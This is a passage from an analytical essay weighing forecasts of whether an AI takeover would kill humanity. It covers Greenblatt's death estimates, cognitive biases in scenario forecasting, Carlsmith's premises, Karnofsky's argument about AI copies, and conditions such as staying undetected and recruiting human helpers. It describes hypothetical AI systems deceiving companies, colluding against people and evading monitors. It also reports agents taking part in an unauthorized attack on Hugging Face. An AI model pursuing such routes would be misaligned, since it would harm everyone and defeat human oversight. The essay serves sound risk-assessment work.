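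### Greenblatt's estimates of deaths after takeover

In his 2025 Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 50% of people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. The average covers many possible futures, including some in which nearly everyone survives and some in which nobody does. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

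He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover. He also counts people as dead if they are changed without their consent so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying, or that they become very different people. The edited humans Yudkowsky and Soares worry about could therefore count as dead in these estimates. People whose minds the AI copied into computers would count as alive if they agreed to it or would accept it after reflection.

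Greenblatt divides the risk among three causes.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill people or drastically alter them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The chances in the last column add up to roughly 25%. (The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.) In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of deaths is therefore:

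0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

Extinction accounts for about half of the expected deaths. The rest come from disasters with survivors, which a forecast of extinction alone would leave out.

The figures for industrial expansion depend mostly on whether a slight motive to keep people alive would lead the AI to spare them. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive of this kind, and about an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. The motive could fail to protect people if the AI were very impatient, if several AI systems were racing one another, or if the AI never got around to acting on something so unimportant to it. He notes that human organizations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities that have little to do with their other work.

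Those who survived might also live in bleak conditions, since an AI with only a slight motive to spare them might boil the oceans and keep them in shelters. Greenblatt expects that building shelters and moving everyone into them would probably delay the AI by less than a month, while leaving Earth intact could delay it by up to three years, though probably by less than one. An AI willing to wait a month but not a year would therefore keep people alive but destroy the planet.

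Greenblatt's optimism rests more on trade than on kindness. The AI might someday meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humanity alive. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate each work out what the other wants and act on it because they expect the other to do the same. In a later comment on the notes, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on human survival. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide the incentive, provided that the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered it more for a different outcome.

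Those conditions are demanding. One reader argued that aliens might just as well trade for a frozen specimen of humanity or a pleasant zoo. Soares told Christiano that one theory of this kind had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. A forecaster who gives no weight to trade should expect considerably more deaths than Greenblatt does.

His own estimates have changed several times, though never because of an experiment or new measurement. In comments on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which together imply a 33% chance of extinction. He later lowered the chance of killing more than 99% to about 20%, which implies a chance of extinction below that. After the discussion of his 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill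 more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

### Motives and timing

Five imaginary AI systems show how much remains undetermined if we assume only that an AI has misaligned goals. Each is a superintelligence that has taken control of the world and has goals its makers would reject. The figures are illustrative, although the impatient AI's loss from delay follows Greenblatt's suggestion that a month's delay might seem to it like a loss of more than one part in a million.

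| The AI in control | Share it would give up to keep people alive (w) | Share it would lose (c) | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and indifferent | Nothing | 1 in 12 billion | Everyone dies |
| Patient and slightly concerned | 1 in a billion | 1 in 12 billion | People survive |
| Impatient and slightly concerned | 1 in a billion | More than 1 in a million | Most or all people die |
| Slightly concerned, but racing a rival AI | 1 in a billion | 1 in 20 | Most or all people die |
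| Hostile to people | Nothing | Irrelevant | Everyone dies |

The outcomes in the table differ because of a preference too small for anyone to notice in ordinary use, or because of how much the AI minds waiting, not because of which weapons it has. "Misaligned" describes all five systems equally well, so a forecaster can't estimate the probability of extinction given takeover just from knowing that the AI is misaligned. The forecaster also has to estimate how likely each kind of misaligned AI is.

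Suppose, with invented figures, that s is the chance that the AI cares enough to spare people, that everyone dies if it does not, and that there is still a 10% chance of extinction if it does. Then:

P(extinction | takeover) = (1 − s) + 0.1s

If s is 0.7, the result is 37%. If s is 0.05, it is about 96%.

The timing of the takeover also matters, because an AI only a little more capable than humanity would face threats from sabotage, missiles and rival AI systems. One reader of Greenblatt's notes considered a takeover at this stage by far the most plausible route to extinction, because killing nearly everyone would make the rest of the AI's plan much simpler. An AI that became overwhelmingly powerful almost at once could leave people alive at little risk to itself. Very rapid progress could therefore make a takeover harder to prevent but less deadly while it happened.

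Greenblatt replied that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI might do better to build power gradually. He also pointed out that human coups usually kill a small share of the population. That comparison is only moderately reassuring, because coup leaders generally need people to govern and to do the work, whereas an AI with enough robots would not.

Weapons and the obstacles RAND described matter most in an early takeover of this sort, when people can still fight back. But Greenblatt attributes only 5 of his 25 percentage points of extinction risk to the takeover itself, and most of the rest to what the AI does afterwards.

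An AI's motives also affect both the chance that it takes over and the chance that it then kills everyone. An impatient AI would be more likely to let people die for the sake of speed, but Greenblatt notes that it would probably care less about taking over, since much of the reward would come too late. It would also be more willing to accept a deal from humans. A forecaster who comes to expect impatient rather than patient AI should therefore raise the probability that a takeover kills everyone and lower the probability of a takeover.

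### Which decisions depend on the answer

Whether an AI that took control would kill everyone has little bearing on whether to prevent a takeover. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and he cares about humanity building a flourishing civilization as well as surviving. Soares cares mainly about what becomes of the rest of the universe, which people would lose in either case. A measure that halved the chance of takeover would also halve the resulting chance of extinction, however likely a takeover was to kill everyone, as long as the measure did not change what kind of AI took over.

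The same is true of proposals to make takeover less attractive to an AI. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests training AI systems to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work, and creating institutions through which people could make credible contracts with them. These measures would have to work before an AI took control, so people have reason to want them whether they expect such an AI to spare humanity or kill everyone.

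Whether an AI that took control would kill everyone matters more to people deciding what to do in case prevention fails. Developers could try to give AI systems a modest but durable concern for people already alive. If Christiano is right about how little an AI would give up by sparing people, even partial success might save billions of lives. If Soares is right, succeeding would be almost as hard as full alignment, and a slightly wrong concern could lead to one of the grim outcomes he and Yudkowsky describe. Greenblatt points out that defenses against pandemics could also save many people during failed or incomplete takeovers, even if they did not stop an AI from winning in the end. But if that AI then killed everyone, the defenses would only have delayed the deaths.

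Whether a takeover would kill everyone also matters when people compare AI with other dangers by the number of lives at stake. If the chance of takeover is 12%, Greenblatt's average of 50% of people dying after a takeover implies an expected death toll of 6% of humanity, while near-certain extinction after takeover implies almost 12%. Someone deciding whether to fund AI safety or another cause might care about that difference. Surveys that combine extinction and disempowerment in one question cannot help with this choice.

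The most contentious of these decisions is what to tell the public. Shulman objected to falsely telling people that they will almost certainly die, because most of them care much more about their own and their families' survival than about who controls distant galaxies. He compared it to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. Every plausible future he could see after such a takeover involved something he would call death, and he thought most people, on reflection, would care about more than pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones.

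## Whether more detail should raise or lower the estimate

Greenblatt estimated deaths after a takeover by considering three causes separately, and Carlsmith estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. Psychologists have found that dividing a question into parts can raise or lower a forecaster's estimate, even when it adds no new facts.

### Details that make a story seem likelier

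One rule of probability limits every scenario. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Human extinction after a war between the United States and China can't be more probable than human extinction, because every future in which both happen is also a future in which extinction happens. Each detail a writer adds to a story lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

People often judge a more detailed description to be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist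 bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They think people judge how well Linda fits each description and treat the fit as a probability.

The mistake is hard to prevent. When 60 students were asked which description they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the longer one. Training in statistics helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake when they rated both descriptions. Knowing the subject did not help much. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, in 91% of direct comparisons, the physicians ranked two symptoms together as more likely than the less likely of the two alone.

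The experiments closest to AI forecasting concerned world events. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students and 115 attendees of a forecasting congress in Istanbul about events that might happen in 1983. Most of the attendees were professional analysts. Some participants judged an outcome alone, and others judged it together with a possible cause. The table gives geometric means, a type of average that reduces the influence of a few very high answers.

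| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
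| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and American consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that each group in the Polish example saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension of relations without an invasion. He then invites readers to count the details their favorite futurist adds to a prediction. This warning about added detail also applies to his own story about Sable.

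The two groups of forecasters could not both be right, but the experiment does not show which was wrong. People who saw only the shorter version may not have thought of Poland, in which case their estimate of 0.14% may have been too low. The longer version would then have reminded the other group of a route they would otherwise have missed.

A scenario can give someone a good reason to raise a forecast. Suppose a reader puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, then reads a scenario that ends in extinction and decides that it has a 2% chance of happening. She has to raise her total to at least 2% or lower her estimate for the scenario. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible or set limits on its probability. They object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probability, because a writer can make a story more convincing by adding speculative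 details that make it less likely.

### Causes that people forget

Leaving out detail causes a different error. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people use a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree for why a car might not start had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw only three of the named branches and the one for other problems. Both groups estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch they saw.

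*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that students who saw the full tree of causes of car failure attributed 7.8% of failures to "other problems". One shortened tree omitted the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Those failures now belonged under "other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. The students gave most of the missing share to the three branches they could still see. A second study found the same thing, and when it also asked how likely a car was to fail for any reason, people who saw a shortened tree gave lower answers.

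Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly as the students. In a later experiment, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject still gave too little weight to the missing causes, but they were less biased than people who knew less.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: people couldn't easily think of the missing causes, they were unsure which branch a cause belonged to, and they trusted the tree to be reasonably complete. Russo and Kolzow concluded that difficulty in thinking of causes was a general threat to estimates of this kind, and that uncertainty about the branches made the problem worse.

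RAND's study of three technologies is like a shortened fault tree, with every other method of extinction under "other." The experiments by Fischhoff and colleagues suggest that readers will give that branch too little weight. They can't show how much weight it deserves, because they compared different groups' answers with one another and not with a count of real breakdowns, though someone could make that count for cars.

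Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. As a general explanation of such effects, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. For example, people usually consider "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" more probable than "death in an accident", though both describe the same event. Tversky and Koehler call listing an event's components in this way "unpacking". It raises the judged probability of that event and lowers the judged probability of the alternatives.

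People might take a list as a hint that its items are common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each participant to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's phone number. Nobody could take a random digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

The effect is not universal, however. Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the total was above 100% in some cases and below it in others. A forecast therefore can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount for each item on a list.

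Applied to AI forecasts, support theory predicts that people will give a higher probability for "extinction through war, disease, a ruined climate or any other cause" than for "extinction," and a lower probability for extinction after reading a list of ways humanity might survive. Pessimists and optimists can therefore both change an audience's estimate by listing possibilities, without providing any new information.

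The conjunction fallacy and the unpacking effect both weaken when people estimate how many cases fit a description instead of the probability of a single case. A forecaster might therefore ask how many of a thousand imagined futures end in extinction, and how many of those begin with a war. This makes it easier to notice if the second number is larger than the first, but it provides no evidence about what either number should be.

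### Multiplying six premises

The table shows how the total in Carlsmith's forecast falls with each premise he adds.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that can plan and understand power become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
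| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith treated the result as approximate. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% before he raised it in 2022, depending partly on his mood.

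Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for what can go wrong when forecasters multiply the probabilities of a series of premises. Carlsmith cites him and describes three ways this method can mislead.

People may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The fifth premise is conditional on AI systems having already done over a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Someone who pictured today's world instead might give it a probability of 10% rather than 40%, which would lower the total from 5.1% to 1.3%.

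People may also dislike giving very high probabilities. Suppose the right probability for each of six premises is 95%, which makes the combined probability about 74%, but a cautious person never goes above 80%. That person's combined probability is 26%. If someone merges the premises into three, the right combined probability is unchanged, but the cautious person's rises to 51%.

Finally, the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. Carlsmith notes that someone could deploy a dangerous system by accident, or researchers could build one out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the risk from AI systems that seek power.

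To check for these biases, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also restated the premises as reasons why people would be safe and got a 95% chance of safety. He admits that this was a weak test, because he was already used to the original six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent. He adds that a short argument can also mislead, because a single premise can hide several conditions that all have to be true.

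Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed Carlsmith's argument and assigned its six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%. Their product is 30%, nearly six times Carlsmith's. Most of the difference comes from the third and fifth premises, on how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop the damage from growing. Splitting the argument into six premises therefore doesn't always produce a low estimate. It also helps people see where they disagree. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, have since estimated probabilities for the same premises.

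But Lifland still thinks Carlsmith's wording encourages low answers. He thinks it leads readers to ask whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. The answer to the second question depends heavily on the number of developers. If each of eight developers independently has a 10% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one does is about 57%. Lifland compares aiming for a safe state to planning for a winning position in a board game instead of just trying not to lose. Carlsmith agrees that it is important to reach a state in which nobody would deploy such systems, but he thinks that planning for a good future in general would bring in too many unrelated risks.

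### Survival as the result of many steps

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) says he thinks survival requires a long chain of events. He complains that people keep asking him how humanity could possibly hit the narrow target of catastrophe, when he considers survival the narrow target. His argument for catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning that only one of several claims needs to be true, and he puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

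Soares lists some things that have to go right. There must be a way to use AI to prevent a disaster, and a leading organization has to know about it and accept it. That organization needs time, so it probably has to be several years ahead, or all its rivals have to be cautious too. Governments must not get in the way. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an advanced AI to study. Managers have to recognize false solutions under enormous pressure, and the technology must not leak to a less careful group.

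Tversky and Kahneman's paper gives this view some support. They warn that people who rely on scenarios overestimate the probability of outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. If humanity needs a careful plan to survive, people will tend to be too optimistic about its survival. But a hostile AI would also need a careful plan, which could fail in many ways. This bias supports Soares's view only if humanity loses by default, which the two sides dispute.

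Soares anticipates the objection that he has made the multiple stage fallacy in reverse. If ten things have to go right and each independently has a 70% chance, the chance that all ten do is under 3%. Soares accepts that this would be too low, because the ability to solve one problem is evidence of the ability to solve the rest. He thinks the items on his list depend mostly on humanity's competence, and that however many problems he adds, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

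An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity handles AI competently, in which case each of the ten things has a 97% chance of going right. Otherwise each has about a 63% chance. Each still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all ten go right is:

0.2 × 0.97¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 16%

That is more than five times the figure for independent steps, and almost all of it comes from futures in which humanity is competent. Soares doubts there are many such futures. He points to the US government's response to COVID, including its ban on private testing, and does not expect an early AI accident to produce a better response. But a government may handle a threat to national security better than a new disease, so the COVID response is limited evidence about how it would respond to an AI accident.

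In a comment on the post, titotal made a different objection. The list assumes, without stating it as a premise, that a rogue AI will defeat people if they fail to align it. Soares also treats misaligned AI as always leading to an existential catastrophe. If there is an 84% chance that something on the list goes wrong, but only a 30% chance that such a failure leads to ruin, the risk falls from 84% to about 25%. Soares's short argument therefore has the problem Carlsmith described, because it hides several further conditions in a single step from failure to ruin.

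The experiments on unpacking also give sceptics a reason to distrust long lists of things that have to go right, because each item is a separate way to fail. Someone who never gives an item less than a 1% chance of going wrong has to put the chance of at least one failure among 100 independent items at 63% or more, even if most of the items are nearly harmless. A sceptic can use the same trick by dividing the AI's path to victory into 100 steps. Someone who never gives a step more than a 99% chance of succeeding then has to put the AI's overall chance of success at 37% or less.

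Forecasters can partly protect themselves by estimating both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of survival. Suppose the six premises give a 5% chance of catastrophe, and a list of requirements for survival gives a 16% chance of survival. If both estimates cover the same outcome and period, they contradict each other, because they should add up to 100%. The forecaster would then have to find out which steps caused the discrepancy, since neither list is automatically better.

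### Routes that need the same thing

The effect of refuting one route to extinction depends on how the routes are related. Suppose there are ten, each with a 5% chance of happening, and they are independent, so that learning about one says nothing about the rest. The chance that at least one happens is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40.1%

If a critic proves that one of the ten routes to extinction is impossible, the total falls only to 37.0%. This is why people with a high estimate are often unmoved by an excellent argument that a particular weapon wouldn't work.

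Now suppose that all ten routes have a shared requirement, such as machines that can keep power stations running without people. There is a 20% chance that the requirement is met, and if it is, each route independently has a 25% chance of happening. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. But the total is now:

0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) ≈ 18.9%

In the other 80% of cases, all ten fail together. Refuting one route would barely change the total, but refuting the requirement would bring it to zero. The last row of the table shows the result if two of the ten routes do not depend on the requirement and each have an independent 5% chance.

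| How the ten routes are related | Total | One route refuted | Requirement refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 40.1% | 37.0% | No requirement to refute |
| All need the same thing | 18.9% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Eight need it and two do not | 26.0% | 25.4% if it is one of the eight | 9.8% |

A forecaster who knows only that ten routes to extinction each have a 5% chance cannot work out the total risk. It could be anywhere from 5%, if the routes all happen in the same futures, to 50%, if no two ever happen together. A list of extinction mechanisms with a probability for each therefore gives much less information about the total risk than it seems to.

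A critic can halve the estimated risk by halving the probability of a requirement that every route shares, without proving that requirement impossible. Lowering that probability from 20% to 10%, for example, would reduce the risk from 18.9% to 9.4%. The critic would have to refute eight of the ten routes to get the same reduction by attacking them one at a time.

It is harder to show that every route shares a requirement. If some route avoided one of the requirements on RAND's list, a substantial risk could remain, as in the last row of the table. Carlsmith's premises have a similar role in his forecast. He says he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more were false, though a catastrophe could still happen without them.

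### Which arguments about mechanism can change a forecast

An argument against one extinction mechanism should change a forecast a lot when that mechanism accounts for most of the risk. Suppose a forecaster considers ten independent routes to extinction and gives one a 30% chance and the others 1% each, for a total of 36.1%. Proof that the main route is impossible would lower the total to 8.6%. Whether engineered diseases could reach everyone should therefore matter much more to people who fear AI mainly because of such diseases than to people who spread their estimate over many routes.

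Even these figures may exaggerate the effect of refuting a route, because they are based on the assumption that the other routes stay as likely as before. An AI that found one route blocked could put more effort into another. This is the strongest part of the chess argument, but it applies only to a catastrophe that someone or something is trying to cause, not to an accident.

Learning of a new route to extinction raises low estimates the most. If a forecaster at 2% learns of an independent route with a 5% chance, her total more than triples, to 6.9%. A forecaster at 40.1% would rise only to 43.1%. It is therefore reasonable for a sceptic to ask for a pathway, since a good answer could change her mind. But the new route must not depend on something she already doubts. If she doubts that AI will ever run factories without human help, ten more scenarios in which it does give her little reason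 to raise her estimate.

Refuting a single published scenario, such as the Sable story, hardly changes the overall estimate. Adding realistic detail to a scenario also changes it little, unless the detail answers a doubt about whether some step could happen. Carlsmith is similarly cautious about his whole argument, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go." He suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered, and he tried to allow for that in his probabilities.

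Evidence about a shared requirement can change the forecasts of both optimists and pessimists, but its effect depends on whether they are forecasting extinction or takeover. Evidence that AI systems need people to maintain their hardware would lower the probability of extinction but not necessarily of takeover, since an AI in control could make people do the maintenance. Evidence that people could reliably detect and switch off a hostile AI before it gained power would lower both probabilities.

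Some pessimists will reply that a superintelligence would meet any requirement that physics allows. To change their forecast, a critic would have to show that meeting the requirement takes years, however clever the AI is, and that people would notice and be able to stop it in that time.

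## Whether greater intelligence is enough to defeat humanity

Many doubts about how AI could kill everyone are about its capabilities. For example, someone might agree that helpers and factories would be useful to an AI but doubt that it could recruit the helpers or run the factories in secret. The usual reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way. Whether that reply is good depends on how much a system's power increases with its intelligence.

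### Capability and power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" combines capability, which is roughly how well a system performs tasks, with power, "the ability to modify one's environment." People today have almost the same biology as their prehistoric ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to human power in the same way. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people with AI to help them.

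Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which people could lose control of AI. AI systems first gain power as they become more capable, and people then lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. They say that people who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step, and so try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in that approach and would rather stop capability from turning into power. A company could give each AI system access only to the resources its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it at a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful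 competitor.

In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank may require two employees to approve a large transfer. An AI would still need both approvals even if it became far better at mathematics. It might deceive the employees, though, so such limits depend on how reliable the people and machines enforcing them are.

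Among humans, the most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful; physicists, for example, do not run the world. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, notes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Presidents have power because very large numbers of people accept their governments' authority. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Patel thinks that having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

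A reader replied to Patel that human societies have to bring together different people's talents, whereas one AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's, and thousands of its copies could then pursue the same goals. This reasonably answers the example of the powerless physicist, but it does not explain how the copies would acquire a president's authority.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, raises a more practical objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, will determine how fast AI spreads. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important users, and notes that the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it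 involves classified capabilities and needs deeper study. That is a serious gap if their argument is to lower a forecast of takeover, since an army might give an AI the kind of power that a careful company would withhold.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies that control their AI poorly to lose out in the market. Their example is self-driving cars, where Cruise, which was aggressive, lost its license and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. But Cruise's safety problems were visible. If a hostile AI worked well until it was strong enough to defeat humanity, customers would have no reason to leave.

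### Karnofsky's army of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI would not have to be more intelligent than people to defeat them. He imagines a system that can do roughly what a person can do by working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so its developer could use the same amount of computation again to run a great many copies:

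copies running for a year = computation used in training / computation one copy uses in a year

Suppose that training an AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second to run. One copy would use about 3.2 × 10²¹ calculations a year, so the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year with the computation used for training. Karnofsky's own estimate, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million. That is over 1,000 times as many workers as Intel or Google has, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computation, so their number might quickly reach billions.

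The result depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. If each needs 100 times as much, perhaps because longer reasoning produces its best work, the same calculation gives about 3 million copies. That would still be an enormous skilled workforce, but closer in size to the US armed forces than to the US population.

Karnofsky agrees that people could also make things harder for the AI systems by switching off the computers, but he does not find this very comforting. The systems might get people to rent servers for them, or deceive a company into thinking they were doing profitable work while they used its computers for something else. A modest amount of safe property could then house a huge number of copies. He compares them to a vast, growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization through the internet, and few people would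 feel safe just because those attackers had no bodies on Earth.

In that comparison, all the attackers are on the same side. Karnofsky explicitly assumes the same of AI systems and leaves the question of why they would attack for other posts. When critics object that many companies and governments would have their own AI to defend them, he replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. That is right only if nearly all the systems join the attack. Kraus thinks there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and that developers might prevent widespread collusion without aligning them perfectly. Suppose a billion equally capable systems are running and 5% rebel, so that 50 million rebels face 950 million systems that still work for people. If a flaw in their training instead turns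 95% of them against people, only 50 million are left to oppose 950 million rebels.

Whether AI systems would side with one another is therefore a key question for anyone persuaded by Karnofsky's numbers. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an unauthorized attack on the company Hugging Face. This shows that one company's agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not intend. It is weaker evidence about whether differently trained systems from rival companies would join forces against everyone else.

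Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares hostile AI systems to people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid fights they would lose and act quickly when they see a chance to win together. Kraus is more hopeful about warnings. In the Sable story, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for the AI's attacks, and nobody suspects that an AI is behind a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds this seriously implausible in a world with such capable AI.

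Karnofsky's argument makes forecasts of takeover depend less on superintelligence. Proof that no machine will ever far exceed the best human minds would not refute it. But by "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his argument leaves open whether humanity would die out.

### Four things an AI would need

Most routes to takeover or extinction require the AI to do some combination of four things: act in the physical world, get people to help it, stay undetected until nobody can stop it, and keep its power supply and hardware running without people. It needs the last of these to survive after killing everyone. Evidence about any one of the four is therefore relevant to many routes. They closely match RAND's requirements, except that RAND also includes intent.

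| Condition | Evidence that it is near | Evidence that it is far |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in the physical world | Robots, or beginners following an AI's instructions, succeed at unfamiliar practical work about as often as experts | Even excellent instructions fail because the work takes practice, materials or time |
| Getting people to help | People repeatedly take serious risks for an AI, against their own interests | People give small sums or change their opinions but refuse when the cost is high |
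| Staying undetected | Models hide long projects from skilled investigators who are looking for them | Simple monitors reliably catch much more capable models |
| Running without people | Machines keep a power station, a data center and a parts factory going for years, including repairs | Every long trial still needs human technicians or parts that people made |

Tests of present AI systems are better at showing that a condition for defeating humanity is close to being met than that it is far from being met. A far more capable model can probably do whatever a 2026 model can, and it may also succeed where the 2026 model fails, unless the failure has a cause that better thinking would not remove.

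**Acting in the physical world.** Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices, some of whom had help from AI models of mid-2025. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the two groups were nearly equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a near doubling of the success rate. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI help runs from a drop of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 6.

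The result is good evidence that access to a mid-2025 chatbot did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about what experts could do with the same help, and very weak evidence about what an AI could do by directing robots or hiring professionals. The overall success rates also don't show why the beginners failed. A better model could help if the advice was poor, but might make little difference if the beginners needed months of hands-on practice. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help to distinguish these explanations, but no such result had appeared by early October 2026.

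An AI might also need to run its own experiments. Kraus accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares have identified ways for a superintelligence to speed up research, such as simulating experiments and learning more from existing data. But he doubts that it could easily invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories, especially if it were only moderately superhuman.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the real world limits how fast an AI can learn. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of testing safe. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so most of the delay must come from how much data current systems need. That is a good reply about driving, though teenagers start with years of experience moving around in the world. It works less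 well when the process being studied is itself slow. Greater intelligence may help a researcher predict how a material will behave after five years of use, but it doesn't let them observe the result any sooner.

**Getting people to help.** Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They complained that existing tests required too little of participants. Some only measured whether people believed a claim, and in others participants were asked to give up a £20 bonus to charity.

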